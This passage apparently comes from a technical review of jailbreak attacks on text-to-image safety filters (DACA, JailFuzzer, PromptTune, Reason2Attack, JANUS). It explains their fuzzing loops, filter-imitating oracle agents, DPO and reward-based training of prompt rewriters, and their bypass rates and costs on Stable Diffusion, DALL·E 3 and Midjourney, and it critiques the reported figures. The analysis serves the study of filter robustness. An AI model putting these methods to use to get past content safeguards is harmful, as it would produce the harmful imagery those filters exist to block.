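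In an early version of the paper, volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how closely each picture from the re-use test matched its target prompt, and most scores fell between 2.5 and 3. They judged about half of the pictures to be harmful. GPT-4, used as a second judge, was stricter and flagged more than half of the DALL·E 3 pictures.

If half of the accepted prompts produce a harmful picture, a bypass rate of 74.8% corresponds to a success rate of about 37%. This estimate is rough because the volunteers' judgements and the bypass rate come from different versions of the experiment. The volunteers also saw pictures from selected prompts, so the share of harmful pictures from typical accepted prompts could be lower. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026), which used image classifiers as judges, puts DACA's success rate at only about 5% to 15% on DALL·E 3.

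### Which scenes split well

The pictures of violence, crime and discrimination matched their target prompts better than those of gore and eroticism. Deng and Chen attribute this to the scene graph. A violent act has someone who performs it and someone who suffers it, so the rewriter can describe the two separately and leave the act unstated. In a gory picture, the filter blocks the blood itself. The scene graph can't break the blood into smaller parts, so the Polisher tends to weaken or lose it.

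They propose a more detailed graph as a remedy, which might help but probably has a limit. The method works when the forbidden meaning arises from combining permitted things, and some forbidden things aren't combinations in any useful sense.

The same limit applies to copyrighted material. Prompts for cartoon characters and for artists' styles both passed the filter at high rates, 98% in each case when GPT-4 was the rewriter. GPT-4 often recognised the characters in the resulting pictures, since a prompt can list their distinctive ears, clothes and colours. It had more trouble recognising artists' styles, which are harder to break down into visible features.

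The generator also has to be able to combine the separate descriptions into one scene. GPT-4 judged fewer of the Midjourney pictures harmful than of the DALL·E 3 pictures, and Deng and Chen think this is because Midjourney understood the long descriptions less well. If they are right, image models become more vulnerable to this kind of attack as they get better at following detailed prompts. Providers can hardly avoid this, since their customers pay for that ability.

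### What a prompt costs

DACA's main expense is the language model, which providers charge for by the token. Each adversarial prompt has a fixed cost for the instructions given to the three roles and a variable cost for the text that one role writes and the next reads. With GPT-4, the fixed cost was $0.009 and the total averaged $0.035, assuming prices of $0.003 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.006 per 1,000 output tokens.

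A dollar buys up to 83 prompts with Qwen-14B, but an earlier version of the paper gave the figure as 1,000, so the estimates are somewhat uncertain. Including the prompts that fail, each accepted prompt costs about 4.7 cents with GPT-4 and 2.6 cents with Qwen-14B. The cheaper model isn't necessarily the better choice, because it needs more submissions, and each refusal adds to the record on the attacker's account.

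These figures exclude what the hosted generator charges for the pictures and the labor of checking which ones show the intended scene. That labor could easily be the larger cost if half or more of the accepted prompts fail to produce the scene.

### Splitting a request over several messages

DACA's prompts are long, so a provider might summarise them before checking them, but Deng and Chen found in an informal test that more than 95% of the summarised prompts still passed. In another demonstration, they gave DALL·E 3 an adversarial prompt one sentence at a time in a chat, and the picture gradually became more similar to the target prompt as the sentences accumulated.

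Later methods divide the request across separate steps. *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that asks for a harmless image and then for a series of small edits. Human judges counted between 27.6% and 62.3% of attempts as successful on four GPT and Gemini services, though most of the test images were written slogans. In *ColJailBreak* (Ma, Pang and colleagues), the hosted generator draws a harmless picture, and a separate editing model that the service's filter can't reach adds the forbidden object. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) spreads the description over several chat messages and relies on the service's memory to combine them, so the attack doesn't carry over to APIs without a memory. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026)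 names the thing to be edited in text and conveys the change through an accompanying picture. GPT Image 2 accepted 68.28% of these requests, and 62.14% of all requests produced the harmful edit. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a series of pictures tells a hateful story although each picture is harmless alone.

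## JailFuzzer: agents that remember what worked

JailFuzzer tries to combine the good writing of DACA's language models with SneakyPrompt's ability to learn from refusals. It also uses language models to rewrite prompts, but DACA's never learn from a refusal. SneakyPrompt starts afresh with every target prompt, whereas JailFuzzer keeps a written record of earlier attempts and carries it over from one target prompt to the next.

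Dong and colleagues at Shandong University, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and Netflix Eyeline Studios first posted the work in August 2024 as *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models with LLM-Based Agents*. They originally called the program Atlas, then renamed it JailFuzzer in a later revision that describes it more explicitly as fuzzing.

### From crashing programs to rewording prompts

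Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for failures. Barton Miller and colleagues introduced it in 1990. Someone testing a program that opens photos might start with a few ordinary photo files, which form the seed pool. The fuzzer picks one, changes some of its bytes at random (a mutation) and has the program open the result. A check called an oracle then decides whether the outcome counts as a failure. For a photo program, it may be enough to check for a crash. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program's code ran, and keep any input that reached new code as a seed for further mutation.

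*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to chatbots, which required changing most of it. Random changes to a sentence produce nonsense, so a language model makes the mutations. A chatbot doesn't crash when it gives a harmful answer, and outsiders can't see which code ran, so the oracle has to judge the answer itself. The seeds are hand-written templates that work with any forbidden question. A mutated template that gets a harmful answer goes back into the pool for more mutation.

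JailFuzzer's seed pool is a list of target prompts, and a mutation is a reworded version of one of them. Each seed describes a different picture, so JailFuzzer has to find an adversarial prompt for every one. It can't focus mainly on the most promising seeds, as Yu and colleagues' program can with its templates.

Dong and colleagues also wanted to avoid testing every mutation on the service. A filter only accepts or refuses, so each test gives little guidance for its cost and risk. They added a model that predicts which mutations will pass before the program sends any of them. They call it the oracle agent, although an ordinary oracle checks the outcome after the test.

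### One cycle

JailFuzzer has two agents. The mutation agent runs on a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Dong and colleagues tried LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V for this role. The oracle agent runs on Vicuna, which handles only text. All three models are open and have about 13 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues avoided stronger models such as GPT-4, which would have refused the task.

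The program sends the target prompt to the generator, and the mutation agent describes the result and decides whether the filter blocked the request. If the filter blocked it, the agent searches its memory for the five successful prompts closest in meaning to the current one. It identifies what helped them pass, chooses a strategy and writes several new candidates. The program gives the agent these tasks one at a time because models of this size handle long instructions poorly.

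If the generator returns a picture, the program computes its CLIP similarity to the target prompt and stops if the score is at least 0.26, the same threshold as in SneakyPrompt. The program uses CLIP because Dong and colleagues found the vision-language model's own similarity scores inconsistent. If the score is too low, the mutation agent writes new candidate prompts meant to bring the picture closer to the target.

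The oracle agent then ranks the candidates. If the filter refused the last prompt, the agent imitates the filter, using ten remembered successes and ten remembered failures as examples, and estimates how likely each candidate is to pass. If the last picture strayed too far from the target, the agent scores how well each candidate keeps the original meaning. JailFuzzer sends only the highest-scoring candidate to the generator and stores the result in memory.

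The models' weights never change. They learn only from the examples that the program includes in their input, which is called in-context learning. The memory is therefore just a list of sentences, and an attacker can keep it for the next batch of prompts.

### What ranking saves

The target prompt in this example is again "a cat asleep on a windowsill", and the filter checks the finished picture for cats and dogs. JailFuzzer has already worked on some other prompts. The filter blocked several that put one large animal in the middle of the scene and let through several in which the animal was small or half hidden. The mutation agent now writes five candidates, including a close-up of the cat's face, a scene with a second cat, and a scene with most of the cat behind a curtain. The oracle agent gives the first two low scores because they resemble remembered failures, and the program sends only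 the curtain version to the image generator, so the other four candidates use no online queries.

How much this saves depends on how good the oracle agent's guesses are. Say that each candidate has a one-in-five chance of success. A program that wrote one candidate per round and sent it would need five queries on average. A batch of five contains at least one working candidate with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

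so a perfect ranker would succeed in two rounds out of three and need only about 1.5 queries. A mediocre ranker that found a working candidate in half of those rounds would need about three, still a clear saving. The extra work of writing and ranking takes place on the attacker's own machine.

Ranking candidates is harder for this filter than for a word list, because Vicuna receives only their text and has to predict both what the generator will draw and how an image classifier will label the image. Dong and colleagues changed the agents' instructions to say that this filter blocks cats and dogs, since a language model would not otherwise treat cats as forbidden. A real attacker would often know the forbidden category too, because companies publish their content policies.

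In one of the examples that Dong and colleagues print for this filter, the adversarial prompt replaces a police officer's trained dog with the officer's loyal companion. Two of the four adversarial prompts still contain the word "cat", which doesn't matter because the filter checks only images. One of these replaces a cat that has spotted a bird outside the window with a cat curled up on a cushion. The resulting picture counts as a success even though the bird is missing, so an image can reach a CLIP similarity of 0.26 without a good part of the scene.

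With ShareGPT4V as the rewriter, JailFuzzer got 97.30% of prompts past this filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, after about ten queries each. SneakyPrompt had a slightly higher rate in Yang and colleagues' test, 99.43%, but needed about 17 queries per prompt.

### Coming back to the failures

JailFuzzer's memory is empty at the start, so the first prompts in the pool get no help from it. To make up for this, the program goes through the pool several times. In the first loop, it tries each target prompt up to four times and then moves on, putting the failures on a list. The easy prompts succeed quickly and fill the memory with examples. In the second loop, the program returns to the failures with up to ten queries for each, and it repeats this for up to six loops in total. The query budget for one target prompt is therefore

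4 + 5 × 10 = 54.

An earlier version of the paper gives the maximum as 60, the same as SneakyPrompt's budget.

The program starts each loop from the original wording of the target prompt instead of its last attempt. This keeps it from building on unhelpful changes, such as describing the animal more and more vaguely until the generator draws a cushion.

Dong and colleagues took the idea from exponential back-off, a rule in computer networks that makes a sender wait longer after each failed attempt, though their limits of four and then ten don't grow exponentially. The average was 7.04 queries with those limits, 7.76 with limits that did grow exponentially (4, 8, 16 and so on), and 8.20 with limits of 4, 5 and 5. Every version reached a 100% bypass rate on Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. The differences in queries may be due to chance, because the number varied widely from prompt to prompt,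 with a standard deviation of about nine.

The number of target prompts also mattered little. With 50 instead of 200, the bypass rate was 98% and the average was 7.86 queries. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that JailFuzzer does worse with a single target prompt and no saved memory. This limitation matters more to somebody who wants one particular picture than to a company testing its own filter with hundreds of prompts.

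### Results on open models

Dong and colleagues used the same 200 explicit target prompts as Yang and colleagues, and 100 prompts about cats and dogs. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, XL (SDXL) and 3. The table gives the results with ShareGPT4V as the rewriter. Each cell has the one-time bypass rate, which requires a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26, followed by the average number of online queries.

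| Filter | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100%, 2.01 | 100%, 4.16 | 100%, 3.31 |
| Text classifier | 82.45%, 14.65 | 88.82%, 12.10 | 87.77%, 10.71 |
| Image classifier | 100%, 7.75 | 100%, 2.14 | 100%, 2.81 |
| Image classifier using CLIP | 100%, 8.01 | 100%, 3.95 | 100%, 3.71 |
| Cat-and-dog classifier | 97.30%, 9.85 | 96.11%, 6.55 | 94.15%, 6.19 |
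| Built-in filter | 100%, 6.98 | not tested | not tested |

LLaVA gave similar results, with bypass rates of 87.77% to 89.89% against the text classifier and 100% against the word list and the two classifiers that check images for sexual content. JailFuzzer needed seven or eight queries to get past those image classifiers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 17 and 22 for SneakyPrompt in Yang and colleagues' own test. JailFuzzer had almost no advantage against the word list, which is easy to pass without good writing.

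The text classifier was again the hardest filter to pass. It checks only the prompt, so a rewriter can't rely on a favourable camera angle or random noise in the image. JailFuzzer's fluent sentences may also be easier for the classifier to catch, since it was trained on ordinary text. SneakyPrompt's rate against the same classifier was 78.84%, and the language models improved on that by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the rewriter and the version of Stable Diffusion.

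Surprisingly, JailFuzzer got past the image classifiers faster on the two newer versions of Stable Diffusion, where the accepted pictures were also further from the target pictures. With LLaVA, the FID was about 184 for both classifiers on SDXL, against 113 and 122 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, each model's pictures were compared only with that model's own unfiltered output. Perhaps the newer models produced tamer pictures from the reworded prompts, so the classifiers had less to block.

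JailFuzzer's successful prompts worked less reliably when re-used than SneakyPrompt's did. JailFuzzer's always passed the text filters again, but only about half to two thirds passed the image filters. With LLaVA, the re-use rate against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter was 50.45%, while Yang and colleagues measured about 69% for SneakyPrompt. Dong and colleagues list a rate of 100% for ShareGPT4V against the same filter, but this is probably a misprint, because they also describe a drop to around 50%.

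Dong and colleagues also measured how natural the prompts were, using the language model GPT-2 to compute perplexity, which is lower for more natural text. In the DALL·E 3 test, the average was 31 for JailFuzzer's prompts, 41 for DACA's and 797 for SneakyPrompt's. DACA's prompts were nearly as natural as JailFuzzer's but were less successful at getting past the filters. Dong and colleagues attribute this to DACA's single fixed way of rewriting, whereas JailFuzzer's agents can change strategy. They also tested JailFuzzer against a perplexity filter and some other defences.

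### DALL·E 3

Dong and colleagues used only the first 100 explicit prompts on DALL·E 3 to keep costs down. They began each one with a short request to leave the wording alone, because ChatGPT would otherwise have rewritten it. JailFuzzer's bypass rate was 81.93% with LLaVA and 79.50% with ShareGPT4V.

These percentages correspond to 68 and 66 successes out of 83, so DALL·E 3 presumably accepted the other 17 prompts unchanged. The two rewriters differ by only two prompts. A 95% confidence interval for the LLaVA result runs from roughly 72% to 89%, which doesn't account for any differences between OpenAI's filter in 2024 and at other times.

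The number of queries is less clear. Dong and colleagues report averages of 15.26 with LLaVA and 14.49 with ShareGPT4V in their results table, but 13.38 in the text. The last figure matches neither of the others nor their average, and may be left over from an earlier draft. Any of the three would be a big improvement on the 24.49 queries that SneakyPrompt needed on DALL·E 2, although the two services had different filters.

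Failed prompts could add a lot to the attacker's costs. Dong and colleagues define the query number as the number of queries used to find a successful prompt, which suggests that it excludes failures. With LLaVA, 15 target prompts failed. If each used its full budget of 54 queries, the failures added 810 queries, or about 12 per success. The attacker would then pay for about 27 queries per usable prompt instead of 15.

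About two thirds of JailFuzzer's successful prompts passed DALL·E 3 again. SneakyPrompt's prompts had all passed DALL·E 2 again, so DALL·E 3 was less predictable.

As with DACA, it is unclear how many of the accepted pictures were harmful, though Dong and colleagues at least required each to reach a CLIP similarity of 0.26. Other researchers have since measured lower success rates for JailFuzzer.

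### What the agents and the memory contribute

Dong and colleagues removed or changed some of JailFuzzer's parts to see which ones mattered. They first compared three set-ups on the open models: a vision-language model doing the whole task alone, a mutation agent without the oracle agent, and both agents together.

The vision-language model on its own did much worse than the others, with lower bypass rates and more queries. It often classified attempts as successful when the image didn't resemble the target, and it handled its long instructions poorly. The mutation agent alone, with its memory and separate CLIP check, got nearly as many prompts past the easier filters as the full system, but it used many more queries and succeeded less often against the stricter filters. The oracle agent therefore mostly saves queries, which also raises the bypass rate when queries are limited.

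The comparison changes two things, however. In the one-agent version, the mutation agent writes one candidate per round, while the full system writes several and ranks them. Dong and colleagues don't report a version that writes several candidates and sends one at random. But if the candidates were equally good on average, picking one at random would be no better than writing only one, so most of the benefit probably comes from the ranking.

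For the memory they give exact figures, all for LLaVA against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter:

| Remembered prompts given to the mutation agent / oracle agent | Bypass rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| none / none | 81.65% | 12.11 |
| 5 / 10 | 100% | 7.04 |
| 10 / 10 | 100% | 8.31 |
| 10 / 20 | 100% | 7.95 |
| 20 / 10 | 50.46% | 9.85 |
| 20 / 20 | 52.29% | 9.64 |

Without memory, JailFuzzer failed on nearly a fifth of the prompts and needed about five more queries per prompt. This experiment removed memory from both agents, so it doesn't show whether remembered examples help more with writing candidates or with ranking them.

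When the mutation agent received 20 remembered prompts, the bypass rate fell to about 50%, lower than with no memory. The examples were often too long for the model to take in, which forced the program to restart the round, and even when they fit, the model tended to lose track of its task. Increasing the oracle agent's examples from ten to twenty had little effect. The drop in the bypass rate is probably a limitation of these particular models, and a newer one that can handle long texts might benefit from a larger memory. In attacks on models that take pictures as input, *Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* (2026) also found signs that stored strategies make later attacks easier.

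JailFuzzer needed many more queries as the required similarity rose. It averaged 4.05 queries at a threshold of 0.22, 11.75 at 0.28, and 23.16 at 0.30. The average at 0.30 was about three times that at 0.26. The bypass rate fell to 95.41% at 0.28 and 90.82% at 0.30, so most prompts still succeeded.

### Whether later loops succeed because of the memory

Dong and colleagues also report that the bypass rate rose over five loops, from 33.07% after the first to 62.20%, 96.85%, 97.64% and 100% after the next four. The average CLIP similarity stayed between 0.27 and 0.28, so the match didn't worsen as the bypass rate rose.

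The total can rise even if the program learns nothing, because each loop gives it more attempts. Even if each query kept the first loop's success rate of about 9.5%, the total would reach 91% after three loops.

The percentages fit a set of 127 target prompts, of which 42 succeeded in the first loop, 37 in the second and 44 in the third. The second loop therefore solved 44% of the 85 prompts that remained, while the third solved 92% of the last 48. Both loops allowed ten queries per prompt, and the prompts left for the third should have been harder because they had already failed twice. Growth in the agents' memory between loops would explain the higher success rate, and it also fits the much lower bypass rate without memory.

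These figures don't agree with the reported average of 7.04 queries, though. A prompt that succeeds in the second loop has already used four queries and needs at least one more, and a prompt that succeeds in the third needs at least 15. With one success in the fourth loop and three in the fifth, the lowest possible average is

(42 × 1 + 37 × 5 + 44 × 15 + 1 × 25 + 3 × 35) / 127 ≈ 8.0.

The percentages in the memory experiment fit a set of 109 prompts, so the loop-by-loop figures may come from a different run. Or the average may count only the queries in the loop where a prompt finally succeeded. In that case all of JailFuzzer's averages would be too low, most of all for difficult filters such as DALL·E 3's, where more prompts need several loops.

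### Simulating the filter without asking the service

The oracle agent shows that a language model can imitate an unknown filter well enough from only a few examples to save queries. A more ambitious attacker might try to run the whole search against an imitation.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a program of this kind, FGD-Jail, which builds a prompt without sending anything to the hosted generator. FGD stands for filter-generator discrepancy, the possibility that a prompt filter and an image model interpret the same words differently. The program changes the target prompt and keeps the changes that make it look safer to a filter while preserving what an image model would draw. It then combines and improves these changes by evolutionary search, repeatedly altering the best candidates and discarding the rest.

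The program uses public models in place of the company's own. A classifier and a language model stand in for the filter, and the program uses the higher of their two risk scores. A candidate therefore has to look harmless to both, which should make it more likely to pass a third filter that the attacker has never seen.

Using a fixed stand-in for the company's filter saves more queries than JailFuzzer's ranking, but real refusals don't correct it. If the company's filter blocks something that the stand-in permits, the stand-in keeps making the same mistake, while JailFuzzer's oracle agent adjusts its guesses as its memory grows.

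*OrchJail* (2026) applies fuzzing to image agents, which plan a series of steps for each request and call several tools to carry them out. It compares its attack with JailFuzzer, DACA and SneakyPrompt, among others. A filter on such an agent may have to check the whole chain of actions, because each action can look harmless on its own, much like DACA's separate descriptions.

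## PromptTune and Reason2Attack: training a language model to rewrite in advance

Unlike JailFuzzer, PromptTune and Reason2Attack train the language model. The attacker collects thousands of target prompts, has the model reword them, and adjusts the model's weights according to how an image generator responds. The trained model can then reword a target prompt it has never seen, and the attacker needs only one or a few online queries to use the result.

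Training the model in advance moves most of the trial and error to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how many target prompts they have and whether a model trained against one filter also gets past another.

### PromptTune's training data

Jiang and colleagues posted PromptTune in March 2025, and it appeared in the Findings of EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. The rewriter is Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The generator is SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, with a safeguard added. The judge scores the returned picture by its CLIP similarity to the target prompt, or gives a 0 if the safeguard blocks the request.

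For each target prompt, the rewriter produces two versions, and the generator attempts an image from each. If at least one image scores above 0.26, the version whose image scores higher becomes the preferred answer and the other becomes the rejected one. If neither does, the program discards the pair.

With the cat-and-dog filter and the target prompt "a cat asleep on a windowsill", one version might describe the animal's ears and tail and score 0.28, while the other contains the word "cat" and gets blocked. The model learns from this pair to avoid the word. If both versions pass, with scores of 0.28 and 0.23, it learns to stay close to the scene.

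Jiang and colleagues drew 66,000 explicit target prompts from three collections, one of which they built by running a captioning model on pictures from the web. They also report 66,000 training pairs, which would mean that none were discarded, so the real number was probably lower.

### What the training rewards

PromptTune learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching language models which of two answers people prefer. Here the judge's scores replace people's preferences. Write t for the target prompt, w for the preferred version and l for the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model now gives to a version, and π₀ the probability that it gave before training. The loss for one pair is

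loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(w|t) / π₀(w|t)) − ln(π(l|t) / π₀(l|t)) ] ),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training makes w twice as likely and l half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63.

The CLIP score is used only to choose which version is w and doesn't appear in the formula, so a pair that scored 0.28 and 0.27 counts as much as a pair in which one version passed and the other was refused. SneakyPrompt's reward instead scales each update by the score itself. DPO also needs no more pictures once the pairs exist.

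Jiang and colleagues compared this with the untrained Mistral model and with plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred versions without using the rejected ones. They tested on 100 new prompts from each collection and allowed one attempt per prompt. The table gives the average bypass rates over all 300 prompts.

| Filter | Original wording | Untrained rewriter | Plain fine-tuning | DPO |
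|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 28.7% | 83.7% | 85.0% | 98.7% |
| Text classifier | 12.7% | 25.3% | 20.7% | 74.7% |
| Image classifier using CLIP | 36.0% | 69.3% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

Plain fine-tuning did not help. The preferred versions came from the same model, so training it to imitate them may have changed its output very little, whereas DPO also trains it away from the versions that failed.

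Training made the most difference against the text classifier. Against the image classifier, the untrained model already achieved most of the gain, and training added less than seven percentage points.

### What PromptTune's bypass rates leave out

PromptTune's training pairs have to include a picture that resembles the target, but the bypass rates in the table don't measure resemblance. Jiang and colleagues also ran the returned pictures through a separate classifier of harmful images. Of every 100 target prompts, about 75 got past the text classifier, but the harmful-image classifier seems to have flagged pictures for only about 8. For the word list, the figures were 99 and 33. The harmful-image classifier may be lenient, since it flagged pictures for only a third of the prompts even with the word list. But the difference between the two filters suggests that the model got past the text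 classifier partly by making the scenes tamer.

Another experiment complicates this. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the similarity required of the training pairs from 0.26 to 0, the bypass rate against the text classifier rose from 70% and 83% to 95–97% on two collections, and from 71% to 83% on the third. They warn that a low requirement fills the training set with irrelevant examples, but the pictures were no further from the intended ones, as measured by FID. The extra pairs may have helped more than their worst pictures hurt, because the closer of two poor pictures still became the preferred answer.

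PromptTune had little effect on safeguards that alter the image model itself. One of these, MACE, retrains part of the model so that it no longer generates certain concepts. The retrained model never refuses a request, so Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP similarities instead of bypass rates. With DPO, the three average similarities were only 0.002 to 0.011 higher than with the original wording.

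Jiang and colleagues tested the filters on SDXL-Turbo, and tested MACE on the altered image model released by MACE's developers. They did not test any commercial service, or whether a rewriter trained against one filter would work against another.

### Reason2Attack's reasoning examples

*Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later published in the AAAI 2026 proceedings, took the idea further. Its rewriter is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that no longer refuses such tasks. The model learns in two stages to write out its reasoning before it gives the reworded prompt.

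The first stage draws on frame semantics, the linguist Charles Fillmore's theory that people understand a word through a frame, their background knowledge of the kind of situation it belongs to. The word "lead" means a metal in a conversation about old plumbing, but in one about a walk in the park it means a strap and brings a dog to mind. Someone facing the cat-and-dog filter could therefore look for harmless words that suggest a dog in the right setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier hand-designed strategies, such as visual resemblance and metaphor, are all special cases of this approach.

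To make training examples, a language model picks out the forbidden words in a target prompt and looks up related terms in ConceptNet, a public database of links between words and concepts. The model then explains the setting in which each term would suggest the forbidden thing, and writes a reworded prompt around it. The researchers try these prompts on the generator and keep those that work. GPT-4o turns each successful case into a written chain of reasoning. The rewriter learned to imitate the resulting 400 examples, 100 each for sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content.

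### A reward for the rewriter

Imitation gives the rewriter a way of reasoning but no experience of what filters refuse. In the second stage, it writes eight versions of each of 2,490 further target prompts, and each version earns a reward:

r = R_think × (0.2 · R_length + 0.8 · R_stealth + R_effect).

R_think is 1 if the answer includes its reasoning, and otherwise 0. R_length is 1 if the prompt has fewer than 77 tokens, because Stable Diffusion and similar models accept only a limited number of tokens. R_stealth is 1 if the prompt passes the filters. R_effect is 1 if the picture's CLIP similarity to the target prompt exceeds 0.26; otherwise it equals the similarity.

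For example, three short versions of the windowsill prompt could receive different rewards. The filter blocks the first, so it receives only the 0.2 for its length. The second passes the filter but produces the cushion, with a similarity of 0.24, so its reward is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.24. The third produces a cat, with a similarity of 0.27, and receives a reward of 2.

The program subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If four versions earned 0.2, three earned 1.24 and one earned 2, the results would be about −0.9, 0.6 and 1.8. The model becomes less likely to write the refused versions and more likely to write the others, especially the successful one. If the filter refuses all eight and they are all short enough, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

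SneakyPrompt's reward guides a single search, so it penalises refusals more as the query budget runs down. Raising the similarity from 0.24 to 0.27 adds 0.03 to that reward. The same increase adds 0.76 in Reason2Attack, which has no query budget. Reason2Attack's updates also stay in the model, so they apply to every later target prompt.

Zhang and colleagues included partial rewards because complete successes are rare early in training. They compared these with a reward given only for complete success, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 400 new target prompts.

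| Training | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 4.5 |
| Reasoning examples only | 74% | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for complete success only | 74% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial rewards | 87% | 2.6 |
| Reasoning examples, then partial rewards | 90% | 2.5 |

The partial rewards clearly helped. The reasoning examples helped a good deal on their own, but added only three percentage points (12 of 400 target prompts) once the model had the partial rewards. This result is weak support for the frame-semantics stage, which is the more original half of the method and needs ConceptNet, GPT-4o and a round of trial attacks. Someone repeating the work could probably skip that stage with little loss.

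### Reason2Attack's results

The test on Stable Diffusion combined a text classifier and an image classifier, both among the strongest filters that Yang and colleagues had tried. The rewriter wrote up to six versions of each target prompt. The attack succeeded as soon as one version passed both filters and produced a picture that a vision-language model judged harmful. A failed attack counted as six queries. The rewriter doesn't use the responses to earlier versions when it writes later ones. The first version succeeded about 60% of the time.

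Under the same conditions, DACA succeeded for 30% of the prompts and SneakyPrompt for 52%. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 26.6 queries for SneakyPrompt, but their averages for the four kinds of content come to about 20.6. Both numbers are far above Reason2Attack's 2.5. However, each Reason2Attack query asked for four images and counted as a success if any one of them was harmful. On a service that charges by the image, 2.5 queries would cost as much as ten images.

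The judge's verdicts also call for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues didn't report testing it on harmless pictures. It flagged between 83% and 100% of pictures made from forbidden prompts without filters, but a judge that labeled every picture harmful would have scored 100%. The criterion also doesn't require a picture to match the target prompt, although the training reward does.

The researchers tested the hosted generators with prompts that the rewriter had produced for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The success rate was 66% on DALL·E 3 and 62% on Midjourney. The researchers don't say how many versions of each prompt they submitted, so the query count is unknown.

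An earlier version of the paper compares the original prompts with the reworded ones, for sexual and violent content only. The published version omits this comparison. The original prompts succeeded 9% of the time on DALL·E 3 and 50% of the time on Midjourney, and rewording raised these rates to 68% and 64%. For violent prompts on Midjourney, rewording barely changed the rate, from 72% to 73%. Either Midjourney allowed most of those scenes anyway, or the judge wrongly counted many of the resulting images as harmful.

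### JANUS and the case against large rewriters

In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model for this purpose takes more resources than necessary. They write that strong results typically require models with tens of billions of parameters. This overstates the resources needed for PromptTune and Reason2Attack, whose models have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Reason2Attack also trains only a small set of added weights.

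JANUS returns to a separate search for each target prompt, but searches over a probability distribution instead of improving one wording. It starts from two texts, the target prompt and a "clean" copy without the forbidden words. For the windowsill prompt, the clean copy would lack the word "cat". Around each text, the program builds a distribution of similar token sequences by adding random noise to the choice of token in each place. It then mixes the two:

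p = α · N_t + (1 − α) · N_c,

where N_t is the distribution around the target prompt, N_c the one around the clean copy, and α a number between 0 and 1. The program draws prompts from the mixture, sends them to the generator, and adjusts α. A prompt earns the harmfulness score of its picture if it passes the filters and nothing if it doesn't, and a further term in the reward favours variety.

So the generator's responses tune a single number, α, whereas a language model has millions or billions. It is surprising that this works as well as Zheng and colleagues report. Each prompt in a mixture comes from one distribution or the other, so the average score is α times the average for N_t plus (1 − α) times the average for N_c. This is a straight line in α, so its highest point lies at one end, and only the term for variety can favor a mixture.

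Zheng and colleagues nevertheless found that the learned α did better than every fixed value they tried. The learned α is a number between 0 and 1, so a fixed value close to it should do equally well, unless the best value differs a lot between target prompts. They don't report the learned values.

The results on open models are good. The test used ten adversarial prompts for each of 200 target prompts, and an adversarial prompt succeeded if at least one of its eight pictures passed the filters and a detector classified that picture as harmful. The success rate was 58.20% on Stable Diffusion XL and 43.15% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, where the best competing attack reached 25.30%. Using one distribution instead of two lowered the 43.15% rate to 26.87%.

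Nearly all attempts on the hosted generators failed. DALL·E 3 refused 87% of JANUS's prompts outright. JANUS's overall success rate on DALL·E 3 is 3.39% in one table and 1.39% in another, and multiplying the reported rates for the text and image stages gives about 1.6%. On Midjourney, the overall rate was 2.59%. The text of the paper gives 6.20%, but the results table shows that this figure covers only prompts that had already passed the text filter. JANUS beat the next best attack on Midjourney by about half a percentage point. On DALL·E 3, it led by about 1.3 points if the 3.39% figure is right, but had no lead if the 1.39% figure is right.

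These rates are measured per adversarial prompt, with ten prompts per target, so they aren't directly comparable with Reason2Attack's 66%. The two papers also used different judges and target prompts.

The evidence that JANUS uses fewer resources is weaker than the evidence for its success rates. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare JANUS with any language model trained for the task. They did include an attack that uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no such training. It took 54 seconds per success, compared with 82 for SneakyPrompt and 88 for JANUS. They wrongly count SneakyPrompt among the methods that depend on a large language model, although its network is tiny. JANUS does need less memory than a language model, but the paper doesn't report how many requests it sends to the generator for each target, which matters more than memory to an attacker on a hosted service.

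### What carries over to an unseen filter

A trained rewriter could learn general techniques, such as leaving out explicit words, keeping prompts short, and choosing descriptions that image models can draw. It could also learn tricks specific to one filter, such as using a phrase that a particular classifier fails to flag. Only the general techniques should help against a filter that the rewriter wasn't trained against.

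In Zhang and colleagues' tests on open models, the success rate fell from 90% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 78% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 68% on FLUX. The filters stayed the same, so the decline reflects the change of image model.

The results on DALL·E 3 are the best evidence that the rewriter learned something general. Both the model and its filters were new to the rewriter, and the success rate rose from 9% with the original wording to 68%. It isn't clear how much of that rise came from training, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the untrained Llama model on DALL·E 3. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the untrained model already succeeded for 49% of the prompts. If it had reached 60% on DALL·E 3, the training would have taught the rewriter mostly about filters that DALL·E 3 doesn't use.

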